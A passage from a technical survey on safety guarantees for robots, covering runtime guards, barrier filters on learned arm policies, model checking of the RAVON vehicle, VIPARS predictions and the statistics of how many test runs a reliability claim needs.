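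When a higher-ranked behaviour takes control, it may push the robot away from the goal of a lower-ranked one. To reduce this interference, Harper and Winfield give priority to behaviours that are active less of the time. Suppose one behaviour is active 25 percent of the time and another 75 percent. If the less active one has priority, the other loses a quarter of its activity on average. With the order reversed, the less active one would lose three quarters. These averages do not limit how long a single interruption can last, so the design also includes protection modules, which take control if the system is about to leave the region where a lower-ranked behaviour's proof holds.

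Harper and Winfield tested the design on a simulated aircraft that had to fly straight and level at 67 metres per second. One layer of behaviours controlled velocity and the other controlled attitude (the aircraft's orientation). From a variety of starting conditions, the attitude settled into a small region around the goal but did not converge on it exactly, because the behaviours kept disturbing each other. Velocity also became noisy near the goal. They define liveness as exact convergence, and by that definition the individual behaviours had liveness, but the whole aircraft achieved only a weaker form of stability.

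Harper and Winfield acknowledged other limitations. The simulated actuators responded instantly, unlike real ones. The design procedure selects the best action at each point of a grid of states, so stability between the points is, in their words, "not strictly proven". The experiment covered only liveness. A safety proof would need another theorem, showing that the system never comes closer to a hazard than some calculable distance. Barrier functions now provide such proofs for many systems. Harper and Winfield also lacked a theory of layers, which an engineer needs to derive the emergent behaviour from the proofs about the modules. They planned to move on to physical robots, but the paper reports no physical trials.

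### Runtime guards

A protection module is similar to a runtime guard, which is a simple, separately verified controller that overrides the main one when the machine is about to cross a limit. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed a well-known version called Simplex. It has a complex, unverified main controller, a simple, verified backup, and a switch that hands control to the backup while the backup can still bring the machine to safety. Engineers later applied the idea to many other systems under the name runtime assurance. Since the proof concerns only the backup and the switch, the main controller can be a set of behaviours, a planner or a neural network.

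For a wheeled robot, the simplest backup is to brake, so the switch has to operate before the robot is too close to stop. Suppose that the robot travels at speed v, takes a time τ to react, and then slows by a constant a every second. It covers vτ metres before the brakes take effect. Braking takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2a) metres. The stopping distance is therefore

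vτ + v²/(2a)

A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and a braking deceleration of 2 m/s², travels 0.45 metres before it brakes and 0.56 metres while braking, or 1.01 metres in total. To stop half a metre from a wall, it has to start reacting when it is 1.51 metres away, or 1.71 metres if the range sensor may be wrong by 0.2 metres.

The inputs to this formula can change after installation, for instance when a heavier load weakens the braking. A person can also walk towards the robot. At 1.4 metres per second, they would cover almost 1.5 metres in the 1.05 seconds the robot takes to stop. The guard would have to react when the person is about 2.5 metres away for the robot to stop before contact, and the person could still walk into the stationary robot. Researchers have formally verified a stopping behaviour for one behaviour-based robot, the off-road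 vehicle RAVON.

A guard therefore only limits what the robot does. If a box blocks the corridor, the go-to-goal behaviour can keep commanding the robot to drive forwards and the guard can keep stopping it indefinitely, without violating the guarantee.

Ulus and Belta (2019), in *Reactive Control Meets Runtime Verification*, added monitors built from formal rules to a reactive controller. The robot generates possible speed and steering commands and calculates where each would take it over the next short period. The monitors discard every command that would bring the robot dangerously close to an obstacle or send it the wrong way through a one-way area. The controller chooses the best remaining command, or brakes fully if none remain. Because a robot that looks only a short distance ahead can get stuck in a corner, Ulus and Belta also added a layer that plans a route through doors and intersections.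 This layer supports liveness, which the monitors for collisions and one-way areas do not provide. Four simulated robots avoided each other and carried out their missions, but the simulation supplied the exact positions of all nearby obstacles, so it did not test the effect of sensor errors.

### Guards on learned policies

Recent experiments with guards mostly use learned policies instead of behaviour-based controllers, especially policies that control a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. The guard acts only on the policy's output commands, so the experiments give some indication of how well a barrier proof holds when its assumptions are only approximately true.

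In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) added a guard to a policy called π0.5 without retraining it. The system identifies an object that the arm should not disturb, encloses it in an ellipsoid, and tracks it with a camera. Five more ellipsoids represent the gripper, wrist and forearm. At each step, the guard looks for the command closest to the policy's own that satisfies a barrier condition for all five. The simulated tests covered six conditions, with 624 runs in each, and the object moved in five of the conditions. A run counted as a collision if the arm disturbed the object by more than a millimetre.

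In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) guarded the whole arm and anything it was holding. Their barrier function solves an equation over the free space around the arm and is zero on every obstacle surface. They tested it alongside VLSA, a 2025 guard that protects only the end of the arm, using the same policy in 1,600 simulated runs among obstacles.

| Test | Guard | Runs with a collision | Tasks completed | Completed without collision |
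|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal | none | 65.6% | 62.9% | 29.4% |
| Agarwal | five ellipsoids | 27.3% | 61.4% | 50.4% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | none | 76.9% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | VLSA | 27.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | whole arm and held object | 8.8% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

The two tests used different obstacle motions and different definitions of a collision, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Within each test, the guards greatly reduced collisions, but their effect on task completion varied. With the whole-arm guard, the robot had about a third as many collisions as with VLSA but completed fewer tasks. In one group of tasks, which varied the object to be picked up, the whole-arm guard reduced completion from 49.5 to 39.0 percent. Wilkinson and colleagues report that the policy sometimes tried to pick up an object that the guard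 prevented it from touching, much like the delivery robot in front of the box.

The remaining collisions show where the assumptions failed. In the condition where the object moved furthest from its starting point, Agarwal recorded collisions in 46.0 percent of runs without a guard and 22.4 percent with one. When the simulator supplied the object's exact shape and motion, guarded runs still ended in collision 18.4 percent of the time, so imperfect vision accounted for only a small part of the remainder. The guard also relied on an approximate model of how the arm's links move, left the elbow and upper arm unprotected, and did not account for the object's speed between camera updates. If no command satisfied the barrier condition, it let the policy's command through, whereas Ulus and Belta's controller would have braked. Agarwal lists the conditions under which the proof holds, including a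 stationary object and exact geometry, and treats the reduction in collisions as an empirical result.

Wilkinson and colleagues similarly require that the sensors never underestimate the space an obstacle occupies. They attribute the remaining collisions to obstacles that never appeared on camera, held objects that slipped in the gripper, and quirks of the simulator.

Some guards learn the limit itself from data. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) reports that such guards reduced collisions, but versions relying on camera images still collided often in two tasks. Versions that received the exact state from the simulator completed more tasks. Results also depend on the choice of test. In *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), the researchers chose an obstacle speed slow enough for a competent guard to handle.

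Trials on physical robots have been much smaller. Wilkinson and colleagues demonstrated their guard on a real arm while a person and a ball repeatedly entered its workspace, but they did not report success rates. Agarwal ran 16 trials with the guard and 16 without. The arm touched the object in 3 of the guarded trials and 11 of the unguarded ones. It completed the task in 11 of the guarded trials and 13 of the unguarded ones. With so few trials, the 95 percent confidence interval for the guarded contact rate runs from about 4 to 46 percent.

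## Formal verification of behaviour-based robots, compared with physical runs

A behaviour-based controller is a program, and computer scientists can prove things about programs with methods such as model checking, which examines every state that a program can reach. An engineer describes the program as a finite set of states with rules for moving between them, and writes the requirement in a temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "always" and "eventually". If the requirement fails, the model checker can output a counterexample, a sequence of steps that leads to the failure. A very coarse model of the delivery robot might record only whether an obstacle is near, whether the robot detects the beacon, and which of the three behaviours controls the wheels. Priority arbitration allows only four of the 12 combinations, because the first two facts determine the third. Go to goal never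 has control in the two states with an obstacle near, so the requirement "the robot never heads for the goal while an obstacle is near" holds. If a programmer ranked go to goal first, the model checker would find that the requirement fails in the state where the robot detects both an obstacle and the beacon. With finitely many states the search always ends in principle, though a large model can exceed the computer's memory.

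### The stopping behaviours of RAVON

RAVON is a four-wheeled off-road vehicle from the University of Kaiserslautern. It is 2.35 metres long, weighs 400 kilograms and drives at up to 3 metres per second. It detects obstacles with a stereo camera and two laser scanners, and other sensors measure its tilt.

Each behaviour on RAVON outputs a proposed command and an activity between 0 and 1. Fusion modules average the proposals, weighted by activity:

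u = (a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + …) / (a₁ + a₂ + …)

Suppose a navigation behaviour requests 2 metres per second and an obstacle raises the activity of a slow-down behaviour to 0.25. The slow-down behaviour requests a velocity of zero. It also inhibits the module that passes on the navigation request, reducing that module's activity from 1 to 0.75. The average of the two velocities, weighted by activity, is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 0, or 1.5 metres per second. As the obstacle gets closer, the slow-down behaviour becomes more active and the vehicle slows further.

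In *Formal Verification of Safety Behaviours of the Outdoor Robot RAVON*, Proetzsch, Berns and colleagues rewrote the slowing and stopping behaviours in Quartz, a programming language with a precise mathematical meaning. They then checked the program against eight specifications, including that the commanded velocity never exceeds the velocity the higher layers request, and that it is zero whenever the laser scanner reports an obstacle at or inside a set stopping distance. For each specification of the form "if A, then B", they also checked that A can occur. Otherwise "if an obstacle is near, stop" would be trivially true of a program in which no obstacle ever counted as near.

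The model checker needed whole numbers, so the precision of velocities and sensor readings depended on how many bits represented each value:

| Bits per value | Reachable states | Run time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,024 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 8,192 | 1.59 |
| 5 | 65,536 | 2.54 |
| 6 | 524,288 | 3.87 |
| 7 | about 4.2 million | 5.54 |
| 8 | 33,554,432 | 8.85 |

Each extra bit multiplied the number of states by eight but the run time by at most 1.7, because the model checker represents large sets of states with compact formulas instead of listing each state. Eight bits distinguish 256 values, so if these cover RAVON's whole speed range, the steps are about a centimetre per second.

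Proetzsch and colleagues also changed the arbitration rule, replacing the weighted average with a rule that gives full control to the most active behaviour. Some of the specifications then failed. Depending on the details, the vehicle either stopped without slowing down first or could receive a higher velocity than the higher layers had requested. The change voided the earlier result, but repeating the check takes seconds, whereas repeating a set of field trials could take weeks.

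### A zero command and a stationary robot

Proetzsch and colleagues state that the properties hold for all possible inputs, without the need for testing. The inputs are sensor readings and the output is a velocity command, so they proved that the commanded speed is zero when the sensor reads "near". This is a narrower claim than that the robot does not hit anything.

A sensor can miss an obstacle, for example, and a heavy vehicle takes time to stop. With the reaction time of 0.3 seconds and the braking of 2 m/s² from the earlier guard example, RAVON would need 3.15 metres to stop from its top speed, and more on a wet slope. The specification doesn't require its stopping distance to be long enough, so a program that stopped the wheels ten centimetres from an obstacle could also satisfy it.

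Lyons, Arkin and colleagues (2017) make the same criticism in *Establishing A-Priori Performance Guarantees for Robot Missions that include Localization Software*. They argue that, without an environment model, the RAVON study verified only that the software issues appropriate velocity commands. Their paper *Performance Verification for Robot Missions in Uncertain Environments* illustrates the general problem with a bomb-disposal robot. An engineer might prove that the robot has cut the power wire without proving that the bomb has not exploded.

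They also object that a program rewritten for verification may differ from the one that runs on the robot. This objection is weaker for RAVON, because Proetzsch and colleagues generated new code from the verified version and replaced the original code with it.

### Adding sensors and obstacles

In *Analysis and Verification of Complex Robot Systems using Behaviour-Based Control*, Kiekbusch (2016) added some of the missing surroundings to a model of the robot RAVON, whose control network by then had more than 400 components. Her model includes the scene around the robot (such as "obstacle in front"), each physical sensor, the software that interprets its readings, and possible failures of the sensors and the software.

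She asked whether the module that slows the robot can stay inactive while there is an obstacle in front. The model checker found that it can if sensors fail. She then excluded failures step by step and found that the module always becomes active if the three-dimensional laser scanner and one of the programs that interpret its readings both work. An operator can use this result to see which parts have to work. The analysis also revealed that a module for slowing down near obstacles on the right could never become active, because nothing was connected to its input.

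The extra detail took a lot of computing time and memory to check. A small group of behaviours with one sensor had 13,371 states, and the model checker needed a few seconds and about 40 megabytes of memory. The larger group around it had 876,428,843 states and needed 6.6 hours and more than 200 gigabytes. A group of 118 components exceeded the available memory. Kiekbusch removed the components that could not affect the question, but the remaining 32 were still too many for some checks. She then replaced whole groups with single components and verified the groups one at a time, choosing by hand which to examine next.

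Behaviours in this model are either active or inactive, so the result establishes when the slow-down module switches on, but not how far the robot travels before it stops.

### How VIPARS calculates a probability

Neither RAVON study produces the probability that an operational guarantee needs. VIPARS, the verification software of Lyons and colleagues, does. It works in five steps:

1. The designer draws the mission in a graphical editor called MissionLab, as a diagram of behaviours and the sensor events that switch between them.
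2. The designer chooses models of the robot, its sensors and its surroundings, and sets a criterion, such as an 80 percent chance of reaching a room within a time limit.
3. A translator turns the mission into processes that run as loops, like those in the chosen models. The loop for a go-to-goal behaviour reads the robot's position and sends a velocity. The loop for the robot receives the velocity, adds random error and sends back a new position.
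4. VIPARS traces the messages between the loops until it finds a joint cycle, after which every loop is back at its beginning. From this cycle it derives equations that give the next value of each variable from the current values.
5. VIPARS applies the equations repeatedly to probability distributions instead of single values. After each cycle it calculates the probability that the robot has met the criterion.

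For a robot that drives in a straight line, the main equation is

new position = old position + (commanded velocity + random error) × cycle time

Suppose the delivery robot drives at 0.5 metres per second towards a mark 10 metres away. Each cycle lasts one second and adds an independent position error with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. After n cycles the expected position is 0.5n metres, with a standard deviation of 5√n centimetres. The probability that the robot is past the mark is about 1 percent after 19 seconds, 50 percent after 20 and 99 percent after 21.

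Real missions need more complicated distributions, which VIPARS represents as weighted sums of bell curves. If a robot is approaching a narrow doorway, one curve might represent the positions from which it gets through, and smaller curves on either side might represent the positions from which it hits the wall.

### Two predictions and 146 runs

In 2015 the developers published two comparisons between VIPARS predictions and runs of a Pioneer 3-AT, a four-wheeled research robot. In the waypoint mission, the robot drove up a ramp, entered a building through its loading dock, followed a hallway about 40 metres long, turned a corner and entered a room. It calculated its position only from its own movements, and its obstacle avoidance was off. In the search mission, the robot wandered around a room of about 10 by 12 metres until its camera detected a red bucket, then approached it. A run succeeded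 if the robot found the bucket within 60 seconds. The developers varied the bucket's position so that the 106 trials covered the room evenly.

| Mission | Predicted success | Successful runs | Measured success | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoints | 72% | 28 of 40 | 70% | about 55–82% |
| Search | 85% | 88 of 106 | 83% | about 75–89% |

The developers used a significance test to compare the predicted and measured results. If the predictions were exactly right, results as low as those measured would occur about 39 percent of the time for the waypoint mission and 28 percent for the search. Neither result is unusual, so they found no significant difference and called the search prediction valid.

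However, passing this test does not show that a prediction is accurate. With only 40 runs, a prediction of 80 percent for the waypoint mission would also have passed at the usual 5 percent threshold. A prediction of 30 percent would have passed too, because the test could reject only predictions that were too high. Such a test makes sense for a buyer who mainly fears an overestimate.

The places where the robot failed provide some further support for the prediction. VIPARS calculated success probabilities of 91, 99, 81, 99 and 99 percent for the five waypoints, and the developers multiplied them to get 72 percent overall. The lowest probability was for the third waypoint, at the far end of the hallway, and most of the real failures happened near it, where the robot got stuck at the corner. A designer could have used the prediction to change how the robot moved there before sending it out.

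But the model of this mission contained no walls, so the simulated robot could not get stuck, only miss the waypoint or arrive late. Sideways drift along the hallway may well explain both kinds of failure, but how far a real robot can drift before it gets stuck depends on where the walls are. If the hallway were twice as wide, the model would still predict 72 percent, although the real robot would probably get stuck less often. The multiplication also treats the five stretches as independent, whereas a robot without a map carries its position error from one stretch into the next. The search model did include walls, but its room was otherwise empty.

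Both predictions also relied on earlier measurements of a Pioneer 3-AT's movement and sensing errors on an indoor floor, which the developers had used in the robot model. A carpet, worn tyres or a heavier load might require new measurements. VIPARS therefore still needs physical tests, but shorter calibration runs can replace many runs of a whole mission.

### Why the structure of behaviours helps

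Lyons and colleagues argue that behaviour-based programs have a structure that makes them easier to verify than arbitrary code. At any stage of a mission, such a program watches for a limited set of sensor events and has a fixed response to each. It can therefore be written as a few loops that repeat the same exchange of messages. VIPARS analyses one joint cycle of these loops instead of every order in which they might run, and the work of extracting equations from a process grows in proportion to the number of its parts. Many verifications took less than a few minutes. An arbitrary program may have no such cycle. Some networks of loops also lack one, and VIPARS cannot analyse those networks.

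This argument is compatible with emergent behaviour being hard to predict. The program's regular structure makes it easy to summarise, but the open-ended part of the problem is now in the environment model. The developers wanted experts to supply a standard library of models so that mission designers would not have to write their own. By the 2015 tests, they had built only the models their own experiments needed.

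### Obstacles, maps and a second robot

The first version of VIPARS assumed no unexpected obstacles. If a bin may or may not stand in the robot's path, the robot swerves in some possible runs and drives straight on in others. The original calculation did not keep track of which possible positions had led to a detection, so it could apply the swerve to all of them. Lyons and colleagues solved this by labelling each part of the distribution with a "colour" that links a sensor reading to the position that produced it.

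They tested the new version with two robots that advanced in turn, each waiting for a message that the way was clear. In 100 runs, they placed one to three bins at varying points along the route. VIPARS predicted that both robots would almost certainly finish within two metres of their goals, and almost certainly not within half a metre. At the shortest distance for which the predicted probability was 100 percent, the measured rate was 99 percent. Predictions and measurements differed more at intermediate distances, so the reliable guarantee was fairly loose. The model also assumed that messages between the robots always arrived instantly.

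In another experiment, a single robot corrected its estimated position by comparing laser readings with a map. Lyons and colleagues ran it 50 times on each of two routes. Most predictions were again close to the observed results at the extremes. But with a time limit of 415 seconds on one route, VIPARS predicted an 18 percent chance of success, and the robot succeeded in 76 percent of its runs.

In the example of the ten-metre mark, VIPARS would predict a 50 percent chance of passing the mark within 20 seconds. If the robot drove at 0.51 metres per second instead of 0.50, the true chance would be about 81 percent. Lyons and colleagues recommend avoiding criteria for which the predicted probability lies between 0 and 1. A designer can do this by relaxing the deadline, but a hospital that needs a delivery within a fixed time may not have that choice. An error in predicted timing also shifts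 the boundaries of the uncertain range, because they are derived from the same prediction.

Lyons and colleagues then used VIPARS to check whether the robot needed its map on the second route. Without the map, the software predicted a collision every time. When they moved the last waypoints by 15 centimetres, it predicted success, still without the map. They did not run the robot without its map in either case, so the results show only that the prediction is sensitive to a small change in the mission.

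### Swarms and behaviour trees

In 2012 Clare Dixon, Alan Winfield and colleagues applied model checking to an algorithm for keeping a swarm together, which other researchers had already tested on real robots. Each robot drives forward and turns back if it loses radio contact with too many neighbours, and the swarm's cohesion emerges from this behaviour. The researchers represented the robots' positions on a grid to make the problem finite. If a robot can occupy any of 64 squares and face in four directions, it has 256 possible states, so three robots have nearly 17 million combinations and ten have about 10²⁴. An exhaustive check of a few robots can reveal a flaw in the algorithm, but if it finds none, a further argument is needed to show that the algorithm also works for a large swarm.

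Recent tools often verify behaviour trees, which organise a robot's actions and conditions into branches. Some branches run their actions in sequence, and others try alternatives in order until one works, much like Nilsson's rule lists. Unlike a behaviour-based controller in the original sense, a behaviour tree usually selects among actions instead of blending many that run at once.

*A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* (2025) presents a tool that turns any behaviour tree into a formal model. Engineers can prove properties of the model in advance, and can also run it directly by connecting it to the robot's sensors and actions. Using the same model for both reduces the risk that the verified program differs from the one on the robot.

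Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe another such tool in *BehaVerify*. Engineers write a behaviour tree and its temporal-logic requirements in the same language, and BehaVerify passes both to an existing model checker. It can also generate Python or Haskell code from the tree. The researchers have used it with several autonomous robots, including to verify runtime monitors. BehaVerify accepts neuro-symbolic trees, which combine a behaviour tree with neural networks, so engineers can use it for some robots with learned components.

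## Physical trials of the whole robot: how many runs a guarantee needs

Verification tools such as VIPARS can only account for what is in their models. Engineers can do without a model by running the complete robot in the conditions of use and counting how often it fails. This full-system evaluation includes the effects of a glass wall, a worn tyre or an unforeseen interaction between two behaviours, as long as they occur during the runs. The main obstacle for both behaviour-based robots and learned policies is the number of runs a guarantee needs.

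### The zero-failure rule

If the delivery robot makes 100 test deliveries without a failure, its true failure rate could still be 2 percent. A robot with that failure rate would complete all 100 deliveries about 13 percent of the time, because 0.98 to the power of 100 is about 0.13.

In general, a robot with failure rate q completes n independent runs without a failure with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Engineers who want 95 percent confidence look for the failure rate at which this probability is 5 percent:

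(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Any robot with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5 percent chance of a clean record. For 100 clean runs, q comes to 3.0 percent, so the engineers can claim a success rate of at least 97.0 percent. To plan a test, they solve the same equation for n, which gives ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q), rounded up:

| Success rate to claim | Clean runs needed | Time at ten minutes a run |
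|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 5 hours |
| 95% | 59 | 10 hours |
| 99% | 299 | 50 hours |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 21 days, day and night |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | 208 days, day and night |

For small failure rates q, the number of runs needed, n, is close to 3 divided by q, so showing a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many runs. Even if all 106 search runs that Lyons and colleagues made with their Pioneer robot had succeeded, they would have supported a claimed success rate of only 97.2 percent.

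Showing 99 percent reliability takes 299 runs if none fail, 473 if one fails, and 628 if two fail. The engineers have to choose one of these plans before they start. If they plan 299 runs and extend the test to 473 only when a failure occurs, a robot that fails 1 percent of the time has a 7.6 percent chance of passing instead of 5 percent.

A robot also has to be much more reliable than claimed to have a good chance of passing. One that succeeds 99.5 percent of the time meets the 99 percent criterion, but it has only a 22 percent chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. With a success rate of 99.9 percent, the chance of passing is 74 percent.

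### When the rule applies

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, that the robot stays the same throughout, and that conditions occur as often in the tests as they will in use.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that shared setups, shared operators and continuous operation can make the results of robot trials depend on one another. If the delivery robot's success depended entirely on the day's weather, because low sun blinds its sensors, 299 runs over ten days would in effect give engineers only ten observations. Ten days without a failure would support a success rate of only 74 percent. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, likewise says that the evidence for claims about unseen objects depends on how many objects the researchers tried, not how many times the robot handled each one.

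The robot has to stay the same throughout the trials because each run is evidence only about the version tested. A new sensor or software release resets the count to zero. *Physical AI* notes that even a different control rate changes the system being tested.

The last assumption is that the test runs are a random sample of the deliveries the robot will make. If engineers test in the evening, when the corridors are empty, they learn only how the robot performs then. A hospital could instead pick test deliveries at random from a log of its porters' trips and run each one at the time of day recorded.

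Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, advise researchers to write down the number of runs and the rule for choosing starting conditions before they collect any data. They say a confidence bound is invalid if researchers continue until enough runs have gone well, or if conditions drift during testing, for instance as the sun sets. Restarting the count after every failure has a similar effect. A robot that fails slightly more than 1 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of completing 299 runs without a failure, but about a 40 percent chance of doing so at least once in ten such tests.

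### Failures that must almost never happen

A hospital may accept one late parcel in a hundred, but not one injury in a hundred trips. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) examined how long testing would take to show that such serious failures are rare enough. They were considering systems such as aircraft and nuclear reactors, where the required probability of failure is typically between one in ten million and one in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours.

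Their example is a system that may fail once in a billion ten-hour missions. Its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. To estimate a failure rate in their way, testers have to wait for at least one failure, and the expected wait is this mean time divided by the number of copies on test:

| Copies on test | Expected time to first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
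| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli add that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies. One failure also gives a very imprecise estimate of the failure rate. The zero-failure rule, at 95 percent confidence, requires about three times as many hours as the average time to one failure at the target rate.

Butler and Finelli then considered whether testing could be shortened by extrapolating from the fall in the failure rate as programmers find and fix faults. In an earlier experiment, one program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as its programmers removed six faults. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to these figures and calculated that the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the time would range from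 45,000 to 680,000 years, even assuming the trend continued perfectly.

Slow systems that testers can run at high speed are an exception. If a program receives one input a day and testers can try an input every tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 1.3 years. A mobile robot gains little from this. The delivery robot reads its sensors ten times a second, the rate in Butler and Finelli's main example, and testers cannot speed up its wheels or the people around it.

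The argument concerns extremely low failure rates and does not discredit testing in general. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, also concludes that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing of software at its most demanding safety level, but also recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

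Even less extreme targets may be impractical for a robot buyer to confirm through trials. To show that the delivery robot injures someone at most once in a million hours, its makers would have to run it for about three million hours without an injury, which would take 342 years with one robot or 3.4 years with a hundred. The same arithmetic applies to driving mileage. Robot makers therefore have to support claims about rare injuries with other evidence, such as a proof about the runtime guard and measurements of the robot's brakes and sensors.

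### Counting situational variants

The run counts so far support a single claim about the robot's use as a whole, but a buyer may want to know that the robot works in each situation it will meet. For example, six factors could affect a delivery: floor surface, lighting, load, corridor width, number of people and type of obstacle. With five levels of each, there are 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations. Making 299 runs in each would take about 4.7 million runs, or 89 years for one robot working without a break. Even a robot that fails only once in 10,000 runs would fail about 467 times during the test, and each combination in which it failed would then need more runs.

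Software testers often deal with large numbers of combinations by covering every pair of levels instead of every full combination. For six factors with five levels each, 25 runs are enough. If the levels of each factor are numbered from 0 to 4, and a and b are the levels of the first two factors, the runs use every combination of a and b. The other four factors take the levels a + b, a + 2b, a + 3b and a + 4b, modulo 5. Each run covers 15 pairs of levels, one for each pair of factors, and the 25 runs together cover all 375 pairs of levels exactly once.

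If a wet floor combined with a heavy load always makes the robot fail, one of these runs will show it. The runs may miss a failure that depends on three factors, because the design covers only 500 of the 2,500 possible triples of levels. Such failures are plausible in behaviour-based robots. In Koren and Borenstein's analysis, for instance, whether a robot drives steadily depends on corridor width, speed and steering delay together. The runs can also miss intermittent faults. If a pair of levels causes a failure one time in ten, a single run with that pair has a 90 percent chance of missing it.

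The pairwise design cannot be used to estimate the robot's probability of success, because engineers choose its runs to cover combinations rather than to sample actual use. After 25 clean runs, the zero-failure rule would give an upper limit of 11 percent on the failure rate, which would be meaningless for the hospital because the design gives each floor surface five runs even if the robot spends 95 percent of its time on one surface.

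Engineers can instead pick variants at random, with each as likely to be picked as it is to occur in use. They then again need 299 runs without a failure to claim a 99 percent success rate, however many variants there are. But this rate is an average across variants. If all 15,625 variants are equally common, the robot could fail every time in 156 of them and still have an average success rate just above 99 percent.

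This can matter a great deal to individual users. Suppose that the delivery robot serves 200 doors equally often and always succeeds except at one, where a glass panel confuses its sensors and the resident never receives a parcel. Its overall success rate is 99.5 percent, so a guarantee of 99 percent is true. There is a 22 percent chance that 299 random deliveries never include that door, in which case the engineers would see no failures. To claim 99 percent for every door, they would need 299 runs without a failure at each, or 59,800 runs.

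| Test plan | Runs | What an entirely clean record supports |
|---|---|---|
| 299 runs in every variant | 4,671,875 | At least 99% success in each variant |
| Pairwise design | 25 | No pair of levels makes the robot fail every time |
| Random sample from use | 299 | At least 99% success on average |

Engineers can combine these plans. They might use the pairwise runs to look for faults, repair what they find, and then draw a fresh random sample to support the guarantee. Extra runs at a few doors or variants that worry them would support separate claims about those cases.

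### Performance in unseen environments

Makers often want to sell a robot for buildings they have never visited. They can apply the same reasoning by treating each building as one observation, if they draw the test buildings at random from those where customers will use the robot. A learned policy may score well in the environments engineers used to train it only because it has adapted to them.

PAC-Bayes theory gives a bound that allows for this. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". *PAC-Bayes Control* (2018) applied the theory to robots, including a small Parrot Swing drone that flew among obstacles. The method has four steps:

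1. Before seeing the training environments, the engineers choose a probability distribution over possible controllers, called the prior.
2. They collect N environments and measure how well controllers perform in them, on a cost scale from 0 for success to 1 for failure.
3. They shift the distribution towards controllers that do well. The result is called the posterior, and the robot draws its controller from it at random.
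4. They calculate an upper limit on the average cost in new environments.

In a standard version of the theorem, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

C ≤ Ĉ + √((K + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N))

Here C is the expected cost in new environments, Ĉ is the average cost in the training environments, and K measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. The square root is a penalty for adapting to the training environments. With 1,000 environments, a failure rate of 5 percent in training, K = 5 and δ = 0.05, the failure rate in new environments is at most 12.8 percent. If training moves the distribution much further, to K = 50, the limit rises to 21.9 percent. With K = 5 and 10,000 environments, the limit falls to 7.6 percent.

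Testing in environments not used in training gives a tighter limit. If a finished robot fails in 50 of 1,000 such environments, the exact calculation gives an upper limit of about 6.3 percent on its failure rate. With PAC-Bayes, however, engineers can use the same environments for training and for the guarantee.

A good prior keeps K small. *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning* (2020) describes a prior learned from human demonstrations and then adjusted using new environments. *Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) describes priors built with generative models, which produce artificial environments, reducing the need for real ones.

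All these guarantees apply only if the new environments come from the same distribution as the training environments. The engineers don't need to know this distribution, but they have to sample from it. For example, if a manufacturer collects its floor plans from modern offices, its PAC-Bayes guarantee doesn't cover a Victorian hospital. *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026), a review, therefore treats the way researchers generate their data as central to whether a guarantee is meaningful.

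The bound also concerns an average, like the random sample of deliveries, so it can hold even if the robot always fails in a particular building. *Learning Provably Robust Motion Planners Using Funnel Libraries* (2021) partly addresses this with a guarantee that averages over environments but allows for the worst disturbance in a specified set within each one. For instance, a buyer could rely on it in any wind within the stated limits, but not in every building.

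### Recent trials of learned policies

Recent work on guarantees from physical runs mostly concerns learned policies for robot arms. Vincent and colleagues tested a policy that had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. It succeeded in 4 of 50 runs with another red object in view, and in 38 of 50 runs when the other objects were not red. At 95 percent confidence, its success rate was at least 3.5 percent in the first setting and at least 64.1 percent in the second. A buyer who required 60 percent could therefore accept the policy only for the setting without another red object.

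Vincent and colleagues' bound is a slightly tighter version of the standard exact calculation. It adds a random fraction between 0 and 1 to the number of successes, which makes the stated confidence exact and brings the bound closer to the true success rate, especially when there are few runs. Because the fraction is random, two laboratories with identical results can report slightly different bounds. Vincent and colleagues stress that the bounds apply only to the environment in which they made the runs.

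Researchers more often want to know which of two policies is better, and this takes more runs when the difference between them is smaller. *Physical AI* calculates that telling a 60 percent success rate from a 70 percent one takes about 356 independent runs of each policy, at the usual 5 percent significance level and with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites an example in which one policy leads by 18 percentage points after 20 runs of each, but the chance that it is the worse policy is still more than one in ten.

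*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces STEP, a test that lets researchers stop testing as soon as the evidence is strong enough. An ordinary test requires a fixed number of runs, and researchers who add more after an unclear result increase the risk of a false conclusion. Researchers using STEP set only a maximum number of runs in advance. The method spreads the permitted 5 percent risk of error over all the points at which they might stop, and calculates which combinations of successes would justify stopping at each.

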